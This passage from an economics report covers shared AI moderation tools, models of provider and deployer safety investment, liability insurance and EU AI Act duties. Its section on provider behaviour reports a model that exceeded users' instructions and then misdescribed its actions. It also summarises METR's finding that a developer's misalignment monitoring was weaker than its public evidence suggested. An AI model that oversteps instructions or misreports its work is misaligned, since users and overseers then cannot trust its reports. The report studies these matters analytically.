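The licence allows anyone to use the models for free, but running them takes a lot of computation. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing power for this kind of safety reasoning. Like Anthropic, it saves money by using small classifiers to choose which content needs the full check.

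Suppose a forum receives 500,000 posts a day and rents graphics processors that can each check one post per second. At $2 an hour, each processor costs about $17,500 a year. Checking every post would take six processors, at about $105,000 a year. If a small classifier screens the posts first and forwards only 5% of them, one processor is enough.

Newer models may reduce this cost. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard has 20 billion parameters. Musubi's PolicyLM, which was added to ROOST's collection in 2026, also works from a policy written by the user, but it has only 1.7 billion parameters and scores several categories in one pass.

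The forum also has to connect the model to its own software, so that a decision hides a post or sends it to a reviewer. That takes some engineering time however small the forum is, and ROOST's tools reduce the work without eliminating it. The forum must then write the policy, collect difficult examples to test it on, and answer users who dispute its decisions. It has to repeat those tasks whenever its rules or users change. A tutoring app or a bank that put the model in front of a chatbot would have the same work.

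### Why firms give tools away

A firm that has already built a tool for itself can share it at little extra cost. Microsoft needed PhotoDNA for its own services, and Discord was using Osprey before it donated the code. Such firms resemble the participant in Varian's model that does all the work because it has the most to gain relative to its costs. The IFTAS pilot had no such participant, since its eight servers were all small and none of their operators would have built the service for themselves.

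Discord also had a more particular reason. When Twitter bought Smyte in 2018, Discord and other customers lost their protection, and Discord had to build a replacement. Its chief legal officer, Clint Smith, complained that Snap, Reddit and others had already built the same things for their own use. According to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025), ROOST's partners agreed to use the shared tools and contribute code in return. Discord can therefore hope others will help maintain what it gave away.

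Paine and Graham-Cumming present Cloudflare's gift as a way to help start-ups compete with the internet giants. The gift also helps Cloudflare's business, since those start-ups buy its other services. OpenAI may benefit similarly if better safety tools make more firms willing to build on AI models, and all the donors get good publicity.

Firms with these motives may not give what others need most. Roblox has contributed models that detect abuse in voice chat and dangerous patterns in written conversations, which it needs for its own young users. The clinic's medical software is unlikely to get a dose checker this way, because no large platform has built one for itself. Google and OpenAI also sell models that users of ROOST's tools may want to check. Money from foundations makes ROOST less dependent on the two companies, and open code lets outsiders see whether a tool favours anyone.

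Firms can also benefit from the tools without contributing. Platformer pointed out that Meta, Reddit and Snap were not among ROOST's founding partners, but they can still use Osprey. Meta has at least published its own hash-matching tool.

### How long free tools last

Perspective API was one of the most widely used free tools of this kind. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 to score how likely a comment was to drive people out of a discussion. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and *The New York Times* was among the publishers that used it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the closing date at 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool of this type has fallen.

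That may well be true, and users had most of a year to find a replacement. But they had no say in the decision, and no control over the tool while it was running. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool and found that Jigsaw had retrained the model without keeping old versions available. When researchers ran a well-known set of prompts through a later version, it labelled 49% fewer of them toxic. A platform that hid every comment above a fixed score could have started showing comments that it used to hide, without changing any settings.

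Users can keep a copy of gpt-oss-safeguard even if OpenAI loses interest in it, which they could not do with Perspective because it ran only on Google's servers. When IFTAS could no longer afford to run FediCheck, another of its tools, it published the code so others could take it over.

Organizations that have a copy of a shared tool still need someone to pay for its upkeep. Hartmann and colleagues note that slurs and coded language change, so a classifier that nobody updates will gradually miss more. Lists of hashes go out of date even faster. The IWF confirmed 291,273 reports of child sexual abuse imagery in 2024, and a list from the year before would have missed any new images. Software also needs repairs as people find security flaws.

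Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers could build their own measuring tool but lack one because their field undervalues infrastructure work. IFTAS's director, Jaz-Michael King, made a similar complaint about social media, saying that money is available for new apps but not for keeping their users safe. IFTAS had raised over $400,000 in 18 months. King thought that most institutional funders did not want to support a general-purpose charity with routine bills to pay.

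### What public money has paid for

Governments can fund the routine work that donors avoid for as long as voters support it. The Home Office's money for Image Intercept, for example, goes towards a service that is already checking uploads. Public funding is also easiest to justify for this kind of safeguard, because most of the benefit goes to victims rather than platforms.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds open-source software, is funding work on part of Mastodon's problem. In April 2026, Mastodon's *Sovereign Tech Agency funding* announced an agreement worth €614,000, including €90,000 for other fediverse projects that adopt the results. Mastodon is hiring two developers, and the work will take about two years.

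Two of the five projects are mainly about safety. By the end of 2026, server operators should be able to subscribe to shared lists of servers to block, and either apply them automatically or review each suggestion first. By mid-2027, Mastodon plans to build a service that scans posts for spam and illegal material, which operators will be able to run themselves or share among several servers. The rest of the money will go to sharing storage between servers, encrypting private messages and improving the documentation, so the amount for moderation is well below €614,000.

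Some operators may not want automatic detection even if it were free. Evan Prodromou, who co-wrote the protocol that connects fediverse servers, said at the conference Blaede attended that many fediverse communities moderate by hand because automated systems on other platforms had worked against them. Mastodon is making the detection service optional and promises to show users how it processes their data.

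Public bodies can also increase the use of shared tools without paying for them. In May 2026 Ofcom, the British regulator, recommended that services check uploads against a shared database, such as StopNCII, of intimate images to stop people reposting them without the subject's consent. A government could go further by making firms share the cost of harm, for example through compulsory joint insurance.

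The German money pays for writing Mastodon's detection service but not for running it. Servers that share an installation will have to pay for computing and for someone qualified to judge the matches. IFTAS had working software in 2025 but ended its scanning service because it could no longer pay for either.

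## Whether the market spends too little on safeguards

IFTAS struggled to raise money partly because most of the people it protected were not its customers. Firms that sell AI products have a stronger reason to pay for safety, since accidents lead to refunds, lost customers and sometimes fines. Tsoy uses a theoretical model to work out how much safety this incentive produces when one provider supplies several competing deployers, and how that compares with the best level.

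### How the model works

Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots all run on the same provider's model. A chatbot sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which loses the agency money or harms its reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can make such errors rarer by collecting more safety data and training the model on it.

The firms act in a fixed order:

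1. The provider chooses how much safety data to collect, n.
2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer chooses how much safety data of its own to add, k.
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

At every step each firm maximises its own profit, taking into account how the others will respond later. A deployer's cost per sale, before the access fee, is

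a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost of a sale with a perfectly trained model, and b is the cost of the accidents that training can reduce. The safety level of the deployer's product is k + n^ρ. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's general data carries over to the deployer's work, and β describes how quickly accident costs fall as the safety level rises. If ρ is 1/2, then 16 units of the provider's data do as much for a deployer as 4 units of its own, but the provider's data helps every deployer. A model without extra safety training has n = 1, so the provider pays only for units beyond the first.

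Each deployer then follows a simple rule:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Here k* is the amount of data the deployer adds, and k_m is its target, the safety level at which another unit of data would cost as much as it saves. The target equals (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of a unit of the deployer's data and A measures how much profit it loses when its cost per sale rises. Suppose a deployer's accident costs are $25 million divided by its safety level, and a unit of data costs $1 million. Going from level 4 to level 5 saves $1.25 million, which is more than the data costs, but going from 5 to 6 would save only $0.83 million, so the deployer stops at 5.

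If the provider does more, the deployers do less, and the safety level stays the same until the provider's work alone exceeds the target.

### Why the provider invests too little

In the main version of the model, only the deployers bear the cost of accidents. The provider still has a reason to invest in training that saves a deployer money, because it can then charge that deployer a higher fee for the AI model. But the provider pays for the training before the two firms bargain over how to split the gain, and its share depends on its bargaining power, φ.

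Suppose eight deployers with a target of 5 pay a flat subscription, ρ and φ are both 1/2, and a unit of data costs everyone $1 million. When the provider has n units of data, one more unit saves the deployers about 4/√n million dollars in total. The provider receives half of this saving, so it stops adding data at n = 4, where its half equals the $1 million cost. If it received the whole saving, it would continue to n = 16, which maximizes the nine firms' joint profit as long as the deployers keep to their rule.

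With n = 4, the provider's data contributes 2 to the safety level and each deployer adds 3. The provider spends $3 million and the deployers $24 million, for a total of $27 million. With n = 16, the provider's data contributes 4 and each deployer adds 1. The provider spends $15 million and the deployers $8 million, for a total of $23 million. The safety level is 5 in both cases, so the provider's underinvestment wastes $4 million without making any product less safe.

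The deployers could pay the provider to do more. Going from 4 to 16 would cost the provider another $12 million and bring in only $8 million in extra fees, so it would lose $4 million. Each deployer would save $2 million on data and pay $1 million more in fees. If the eight deployers together paid the provider an extra $6 million, every firm would be better off. But each deployer would be tempted to let the others pay.

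In general, a provider that charges subscriptions chooses n = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ)) as long as the deployers still add their own data. Here m is the number of deployers and λ_p is the price of a unit of the provider's data. Removing φ gives the amount that is best for the firms jointly. A provider with weaker bargaining power therefore invests less, and deployers have to make up the difference.

### Competition among deployers

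Competition, however, pushes the deployers to spend more. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Tsoy measures how similar the deployers' products are with a number γ between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (identical). With eight deployers and γ = 1/2, 70 cents of every dollar a deployer gains from lower accident costs comes out of its rivals' profits. Each deployer therefore spends more on safety than the group would choose if it acted as one company.

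Joint profit is a poor measure of how much safety is worth having because it omits what customers gain when lower costs lead to lower prices. Tsoy's measure of "market welfare" adds that gain to the firms' profits but leaves out customers' uncompensated harm from accidents. An appendix to the paper subtracts this harm. The table applies these measures to the eight deployers, assuming that doubling the safety level halves accident costs (β = 1). The last row assumes that customers' uncompensated harm equals the deployers' own preventable accident costs.

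| | Provider's data, n | Added by each deployer | Safety level | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the market does | 4 | 3 | 5 | $27 million |
| Highest joint profit | 9.7 | 0 | 3.1 | $8.7 million |
| Highest market welfare | 16 | 0.9 | 4.9 | $22.5 million |
| Highest welfare after harm to customers | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 | $36.7 million |

The market's safety level is about a quarter too low when customers' injuries are counted. By the measure that ignores those injuries, the level is almost exactly right, and the only problem is that the market produces it expensively. Counting harm to people who are not customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack, would also widen the shortfall.

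Taking the harm into account doesn't always justify spending more on safety. If training cannot prevent most of the harm, the best response may be to sell less of the product, but safety investment leads deployers to sell more by lowering their costs.

The market does worse when the provider's data is useful to so many deployers that they add nothing themselves. With 40 deployers and the same target of 5, the provider would collect about 40 units of data and reach a safety level of 6.3 on its own. Market welfare would be highest at 7.4, but no deployer fills the gap because 6.3 is already more than any of them would pay for.

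Most model services charge per token, which raises the cost of every sale a deployer makes and leaves the provider and deployer less to share. With eight deployers, per-token pricing would reduce the data the provider collects from 4 units to 2.7 and raise total spending to $28.5 million for the same safety level.

### Several providers and new liability

In practice, deployers can choose among providers. Tsoy argues that this lowers fees without changing how much anyone invests, because a deployer that can threaten to leave gets a better price regardless of how much safety training the model has had. This seems right only if each provider keeps as many customers as before. If the eight deployers split evenly between two providers, each provider's data helps only four of them, and the formula gives n = 1. Neither provider would invest anything, and the deployers would spend $32 million to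 reach level 5 by themselves. A deployer that uses an open-weight model is in the same position, because nobody upstream earns a fee by making the model safer.

Another appendix models new accident liability for the provider, which affects investment in two opposite ways. Firms save more by preventing accidents, but the product becomes less profitable, so they sell less and benefit less from lower costs. Suppose a new law adds 20% to the cost of preventable accidents and cuts the margin on each sale by 10%. The value of safety data is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and firms invest a little more. If the law adds only 5% to preventable costs, because most of the new claims concern accidents that training can't prevent, then with the same cut in margin the factor is about 0.95 and firms invest less.

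Tsoy assumes that all deployers are alike and that regulators enforce every rule perfectly. The model also excludes catastrophes. It covers errors common enough for firms to learn how quickly they decline as safety data grows, and firms cannot learn this about a disaster that has never happened.

### Research that rivals can copy

Tsoy's model has a single provider, so it leaves out one common reason for spending too little, which is that rivals can copy a company's safety research. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that AI companies have good reason to fix faults their customers notice. A company that stopped its chatbot from inventing facts would gain a large advantage over its competitors. Companies have less reason to fund exploratory research into new ways of controlling AI systems, because the developer pays the whole cost in advance and others can use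 the result. If a method costs $50 million to develop and would save each of five providers $20 million, it is worth twice its cost, but no provider will pay for it alone.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, wants insurance to fill this gap. Part of his evidence is a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers said AI safety research should have higher priority. Fewer chose the answer "much more" when the question listed work on biased decisions among its examples, which Trout takes as a sign that research on catastrophes is especially neglected. The survey shows what researchers would like, but they weren't asked to weigh the benefits of that research against its cost.

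Preparing for accidents creates a similar problem. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. Everyone benefits from a good joint response, but the companies that keep staff on standby or slow down a release bear the costs. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a shared disaster. Contributions collapsed when the players did not know how much was enough, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. AI developers face similar uncertainty because they disagree about how dangerous their models are.

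### Losses larger than a company can pay

The deployer with $200,000 in assets had little reason to prevent a $5 million accident, and a big enough disaster would put a large provider in the same position.

Trout tested whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers can cover for one company. Based on figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and the answer for OpenAI and Anthropic depended on whether investors would give them more money after a disaster. Start-ups' finances change quickly, so these results may already be out of date.

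Trout concluded, to his surprise, that limited assets were not the main problem at this scale. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. He thinks the race for customers and investors matters more. A start-up that is losing money may fail next year if it falls behind its rivals, while a catastrophe is unlikely in any given year. The start-up therefore has reason to put speed first even if it would be fully liable for one.

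A disaster would also hurt AI companies that had done nothing wrong. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, public opposition and new regulation damaged the whole American nuclear industry. A careless company keeps the money it saves but shares the damage to the industry's reputation with its competitors. In Hirshleifer's terms, that reputation is a weakest-link good, because it depends on the least careful company.

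### How providers have behaved

OpenAI had planned a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, for October 2026 in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. It shelved the model in September after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then inaccurately describe what it had done. OpenAI confirmed the decision, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

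This is better evidence than a published safety policy, because the company gave up sales to act on its test results. But customers would notice and dislike these faults. A deployer won't pay much for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so Tsoy's model also predicts that a provider would fix them. The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a fault endangered only outsiders. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to *AI #195*, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz.

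Anthropic has let outsiders check some of its safety claims. In May, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed part of the company's February risk report and expected Anthropic to change the public version. In October, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which concerns a later report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was low.

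METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

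The review suggests that the present level of safety depends on limits in Anthropic's models that won't last, because the models keep becoming more capable. It doesn't prove that Anthropic spends too little, since METR did not compare the cost of better monitoring with its benefits. A company that willingly shows its evidence to a critic may also be more careful than one that doesn't. Trout lists news reports from 2024 and 2025 of leading developers rushing their tests for dangerous abilities, or finishing them only after release.

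These cases fit the theory fairly well. Providers act on faults that would drive customers away, but there is weaker evidence that they act to prevent rare disasters that would mostly harm other people.

### Fines and subsidies

We can also use the eight deployers to compare remedies. Suppose the best safety level is 6.7 because of harm to customers, as in the last row of the earlier table, but the market supplies 5. A government could fine deployers for accidents or pay part of the cost of safety data.

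| Remedy | Provider's data, n | Added by each deployer | Safety level | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 5 | $27 million |
| Government pays half of the provider's cost | 16 | 1 | 5 | $23 million |
| Fines add 80% to deployers' preventable accident costs | 4 | 4.7 | 6.7 | $40.7 million |
| Government pays 44% of the deployers' costs | 1.2 | 5.6 | 6.7 | $45.0 million |
| Fines, and half of the provider's cost | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 | $36.7 million |

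If the government pays half of the provider's cost, that makes up for the half of the benefit that the provider can't collect in fees. This ends the waste but leaves the safety level at 5, because the deployers cut their own work by as much as the provider adds. The subsidy would cost the government $7.5 million, and the firms in the example gain more than that. Tsoy notes that the government could recover some of a subsidy like this by taxing the firms.

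Subsidising the deployers raises the safety level but discourages the provider from investing. When the government pays 44% of a deployer's data costs, the provider's training saves that deployer less, so the provider can charge less for it and invests almost nothing. Fines avoid this problem and cost the government nothing. Fines combined with a subsidy to the provider reach the best safety level at the lowest cost.

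Fines work less well in practice than in the model. If regulators notice only one accident in four, a fine has to be four times as large to have the same effect, and small deployers may be unable to pay it. Fines also reduce profits, so some firms may stop using AI where it was doing more good than harm. A larger fine also does nothing more to deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible.

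A government that subsidizes safety work has to distinguish it from ordinary product development, which is difficult because the same training often serves both. A subsidy can also fail to benefit customers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models two deployers that pay a provider to train its model further on the deployers' data. In this model, computing subsidies leave customers better off only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. The paper deals with prices and quality in general, not safety, but safety training uses the same services. Public money has a clearer role in exploratory research, where a government can publish the results for everyone.

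### Compulsory joint insurance

Insurance can make AI developers pay each year for the risk of a rare disaster. Trout proposes that governments require the few most advanced developers to insure themselves against specific catastrophes, with cover of about $2 billion or more each. Ordinary policies exclude many of these losses, such as those from the failure of critical infrastructure. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects them to charge 6–10% of the insured amount for cover of a few hundred million dollars and to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120–200 million a year, if insurers were willing to sell that much.

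Trout therefore proposes that the developers form a mutual, an insurance company that its customers own. If they failed to agree, the government could make insurance companies pool the risk instead. In a mutual, every developer helps pay for the others' accidents, so each has a reason to demand that the rest take precautions. All the members would also benefit from safety research, so the mutual could fund research that no member would pay for alone.

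After Three Mile Island, American nuclear plant operators set up a similar system, with a body that inspects plants and a mutual insurer that covers only members of that body. Inspection results affect premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself, though a federal regulator backs the system with its power to revoke licences.

The same history gives reasons for caution. When the accident happened, the operators already had liability insurance, and a 1975 change in the law had made them share the cost of very large accidents, but they would pay only after one occurred. They did not set up an effective safety body until after the accident. How the insurance works therefore matters as much as the duty to have it. Trout would forbid the largest companies from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries, which would have little reason to question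 their owners' decisions.

Pricing the risk would be difficult, because there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from and most of the experts work for the developers. A mutual could borrow its members' engineers and refuse to insure a company that lacked particular safeguards, even if it could not calculate an exact premium. But courts often judge whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can save money by keeping standards low. To prevent this, Trout proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause whether or not they were negligent.

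Two billion dollars of cover does little about losses larger than a company's assets, particularly for Alphabet or Microsoft, which could pay that sum themselves. Most of the benefit would have to come from the inspections and the shared research. For disasters too large for any insurer, Trout suggests that governments could charge developers a premium based on the risk and spend the money on safety. To set the premium, someone would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and developers would have an incentive to argue that the chance is small.

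## Whether rules for one part of the chain shift the cost to another

Fines and insurance let firms decide how to prevent accidents. A government can also set a safety floor, a minimum level of safety that a firm must meet, but then it has to choose which firm. Much harm depends on how people use an AI model, which is a reason to regulate deployers. But in a theoretical model by Laufer and colleagues, a floor on deployers alone can make products less safe, because the provider responds by doing less about safety.

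### A provider and a deployer that share revenue

In the simplest version, one provider and one deployer make a product together, and safety is the only thing they can improve. They act in a fixed order:

1. A regulator announces any safety floors.
2. The two firms agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The provider raises the model's safety from 0 to a level x.
4. The deployer raises it further, to y, or leaves it where it is.

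Either firm can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. Their profits are

provider: s·r·y − c₁·x²

deployer: (1 − s)·r·y − c₂·(y − x)²

Here s is the provider's share of the revenue, r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, and c₁ and c₂ set the firms' costs. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue rises in proportion to y. Each firm's cost rises with the square of its contribution, so doubling the contribution quadruples the cost.

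Suppose r, c₁ and c₂ are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. The deployer receives half the revenue from any improvement. Its first small improvements cost almost nothing, but any improvement beyond 0.25 would cost more than the deployer would earn from it. The deployer therefore adds 0.25 regardless of where the provider stopped. The provider faces the same trade-off and also stops at 0.25, so the finished product reaches 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

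### A floor just below current practice

Now the regulator requires the deployer's finished product to reach at least 0.49. The product is already at 0.50, but the rule gives the provider a reason to stop investing. Without the rule, if the provider invested nothing, the deployer would stop at 0.25, and the provider's half of the revenue would be only 0.125. With the rule, the deployer has to reach 0.49 by itself or give up the product. Reaching 0.49 costs the deployer 0.2401 out of its revenue of 0.245, so it continues with a profit of 0.0049. The provider also collects 0.245 and spends nothing. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and the deployer loses nearly all its profit.

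A weaker floor can do more damage. The provider gains by doing nothing whenever half the floor is more than 0.1875, that is, when the floor is above 0.375. At 0.40, the product is a fifth less safe than without the rule. Floors below 0.375 have no effect, and floors of 0.50 or more can't make the product less safe, because they require at least the safety it had without the rule.

The table gives the results of the formulas for several combinations of floors, with the revenue always split equally.

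| Floor on provider | Floor on deployer | Provider's level | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor on the provider alone moves the cost the other way. The deployer still adds its 0.25, so safety rises to 0.75, but the provider's profit falls by a third while the deployer's rises by two thirds.

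Floors of 0.5 on the provider and 1 on the deployer double the product's safety and leave both firms better off. A floor of 1 on the deployer alone would make the product equally safe, but the provider would do only enough to keep the deployer in the deal. The deployer would do 71% of the work and earn nothing. The total cost would also be higher, at 0.59 instead of 0.50, because each firm's cost rises with the square of its contribution. In this example, adding a floor on the provider lowers the total cost and divides it more fairly, but doesn't make the product safer.

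Even when both firms would gain from doing more, they may need a law to make them do it, because the deployer moves last. Suppose the deployer has promised to raise safety to 1, and the provider has already invested enough to reach 0.5. The deployer earns 0.25 if it keeps its promise and 0.3125 if it stops at 0.75, which would leave the provider with only 0.125. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. A contract could also hold the deployer to its promise, but only if a court could tell how safe the finished product was.

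### When the firms bargain over the split

These figures keep the split at half whatever the regulator does. In the paper's proof, the firms bargain over the split after they learn about the rule, and they choose the one that gives them the highest combined profit. With a floor of 0.49 on the deployer, the provider takes 351/400 of the revenue, or about 88%. The deployer's share is so small that it would walk away if it had to meet the floor alone, so the provider invests to 0.245. Safety still falls to 0.49. The deployer's profit falls to zero, and the provider earns 0.370, almost as much as the two firms earned together without the rule.

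Floors also backfired in simulations with other common bargaining rules. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed revenue split that gives both firms a share, at least one weak floor backfires. The range of floors that backfire widens as the provider's share grows. If the provider keeps a fifth of the revenue, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 backfire, but if it keeps four fifths, the range starts at about 0.30.

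A fuller version of the model lets the firms improve the product's performance as well as its safety. In one example with three deployers, a safety floor that applied only to the deployers made two of the three products less safe and lowered total safety. In some simulations, the provider put all its effort into performance and left safety to the deployer. This may be the most realistic form of the problem, because a provider with limited staff and computing power would naturally use them for whatever its customers aren't already required to do.

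### Tsoy's opposite result

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety requirement on either layer never lowers total investment in safety, as long as the firms stay in the market. In the earlier example of eight deployers, each deployer wants a safety level of 5. The provider's four units of data contribute 2, and each deployer adds the remaining 3.

A rule requiring the finished products to reach a safety level of 4.9 would change nothing. Even if the provider did no safety training, the deployers would raise their products to 5, because accidents cost them money. The provider therefore has no more to gain from cutting back than it had before the rule.

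A floor of 7 makes each deployer add 5 units of data instead of 3, which costs another $2 million and saves $1.43 million in accidents. The rule therefore makes using the model $0.57 million a year less profitable for each deployer. This lowers the most a deployer would pay for the model by the same amount. Because the two sides have equal bargaining power, the access fee falls by half of that, so the provider bears half the net cost even though the rule doesn't mention providers.

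If the regulator instead requires the provider to collect at least 9 units, the provider's contribution rises from 2 to 3 and each deployer cuts its own from 3 to 2. The provider spends $5 million more and gets $4 million of it back in higher fees. Total spending falls from $27 million to $24 million, but safety stays at 5. To raise safety above 5, the regulator would have to require more than 25 units, because only then would the provider's work alone exceed what the deployers want.

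The two models also give different results for rules on providers. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a minimum safety standard for the provider makes the product much safer, while in Tsoy's, a moderate standard only changes who does the safety work. Tsoy adds that a very strict standard could lead deployers to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market.

### The assumptions behind the disagreement

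Tsoy attributes the backfiring to the simplified way Laufer and colleagues model costs, competition and bargaining. An important difference is how the deployer responds when the provider does less. Laufer and colleagues assume that another unit of safety brings in the same revenue however safe the product already is, and that a deployer's costs depend only on how much it adds. The deployer therefore chooses to add the same amount whatever the provider does. If the provider adds nothing, the deployer would stop at 0.25, so a floor of 0.49 forces it to add almost twice as much as it would choose. In Tsoy's model, accidents become less of a problem as the product gets safer, so the deployer aims for a fixed total level of safety and adds whatever the provider hasn't.

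The timing of the agreement on payment matters just as much. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the firms agree on the split before the provider does any work. The provider's pay then depends on how safe the finished product is, not on which firm made it safe. In Tsoy's model, the firms bargain after the provider has finished, so the provider earns a lower fee if its AI model leaves the deployer with more work.

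Changing the timing is enough to remove the backfiring, even with the costs and revenue that Laufer and colleagues assume. Suppose the firms agree on a flat fee after the provider has finished its work, and split the gain equally. The deployer keeps all the revenue from any improvement it makes, so it adds 0.5. The provider brings the product to 0.25 and earns 0.1875, and the deployer's addition takes the product to 0.75. If the regulator sets a floor of 0.74 and the provider does nothing, the deployer has to spend 0.55 to earn 0.74, leaving only 0.19 to share. The provider's half would be less than 0.10, so it is better off investing as before. A floor like this can only reduce what the firms have to share after the provider cuts corners, which makes cutting corners less attractive.

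In practice, a deployer that rents a model at a published price is closer to Tsoy's version, because it can test the model before it pays and leave if a rival's is better. A deployer is in the position that Laufer and colleagues describe if it signs a revenue-sharing deal for a model still in training, or if it has built its product around a particular model and can't easily switch when an update makes the model less reliable. The risk that a rule backfires is therefore greatest where prices are fixed in advance and switching is hard.

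In both models, safety is also a single quantity that either firm can increase. This is a reasonable way to describe bad legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot, which the provider can reduce with general training and the agency can reduce with its own examples. But the assumption fails for a shop's $50 limit on refunds, because the provider never did the work of enforcing that limit and so can't shift it to the shop.

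### What data could decide between them

Neither paper tests its theory on real firms. A good test would be an update that makes a widely used model safer for all its deployers on the same day. Suppose 100 tutoring apps use the model, and 2% of their answers still contain an error after the apps' own checks. If the apps relax their checks after the update and the error rate stays near 2%, Tsoy's assumption fits better. If they keep checking as before and the rate falls, the assumption made by Laufer and colleagues fits better. Deployers may well do something in between and relax their checks a little.

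Comparing products built on safer and less safe models would be easier, but the result would be harder to interpret, because careless firms may both choose cheaper models and check less. Data on fees would help with the question of timing. If deployers negotiate lower prices for models that need more work, providers pay for at least some of their own neglect.

Researchers would need figures on what deployers spend on safeguards and how often their products fail. An insurer or a regulator could collect both.

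### Duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses the word "deployer" more narrowly than economists do. Suppose one company trains a general-purpose model, a software firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses the tool. Under the Act, the model company is the provider of a general-purpose model, the software firm is the provider of an AI system, and only the employer is a deployer. The tool counts as high-risk because it affects people's access to work.

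| Firm | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data | August 2025 |
| Model company, if the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" | Also test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft | August 2025 |
| Software firm | Manage risks, test for accuracy, document the tool and design it so that people can oversee it | December 2027 |
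| Employer | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, monitor it and keep its logs | December 2027 |

The last two dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act shortly before the high-risk duties were due to apply to such tools in August 2026. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards firms would use to show compliance weren't ready. The duties will apply to high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2028. The duties on model companies did not change, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. For now, EU law therefore requires more of the companies that train general-purpose models than of most firms that build or use high-risk products.

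A firm that modifies someone else's model can take on the duties of a model provider, but only for its modification. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing used to train the original model. Fine-tuning for a particular trade normally takes far less, so most software firms stay below it.

Downstream firms are more likely to become responsible for a high-risk system. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, this happens if a firm puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies one, or converts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. The original supplier must then provide information and technical help, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may convert its system to a high-risk use. One sentence in the supplier's terms can therefore leave the next firm to work out for itself how the system works. Model companies must still supply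 their basic documentation, though the Act exempts most of those that release their models as free, open-source software.

The 2026 amendments also ban AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and is stricter for the firm that supplies the system than for the firm that uses it. According to Cooley, a supplier breaks the law if its system lacks adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably get such images from it without significant technical changes, while a user breaks the law only by using the system for that purpose.

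The ban applies to systems, not to models themselves. A small firm that builds an image editor on someone else's model needs adequate safeguards of its own, and these must reliably prevent such images. The company that trained the model may not be covered unless it also offers an application. The editor's maker will probably look for a model that already refuses these requests, which gives model companies a commercial reason to supply one.

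### State laws on large developers

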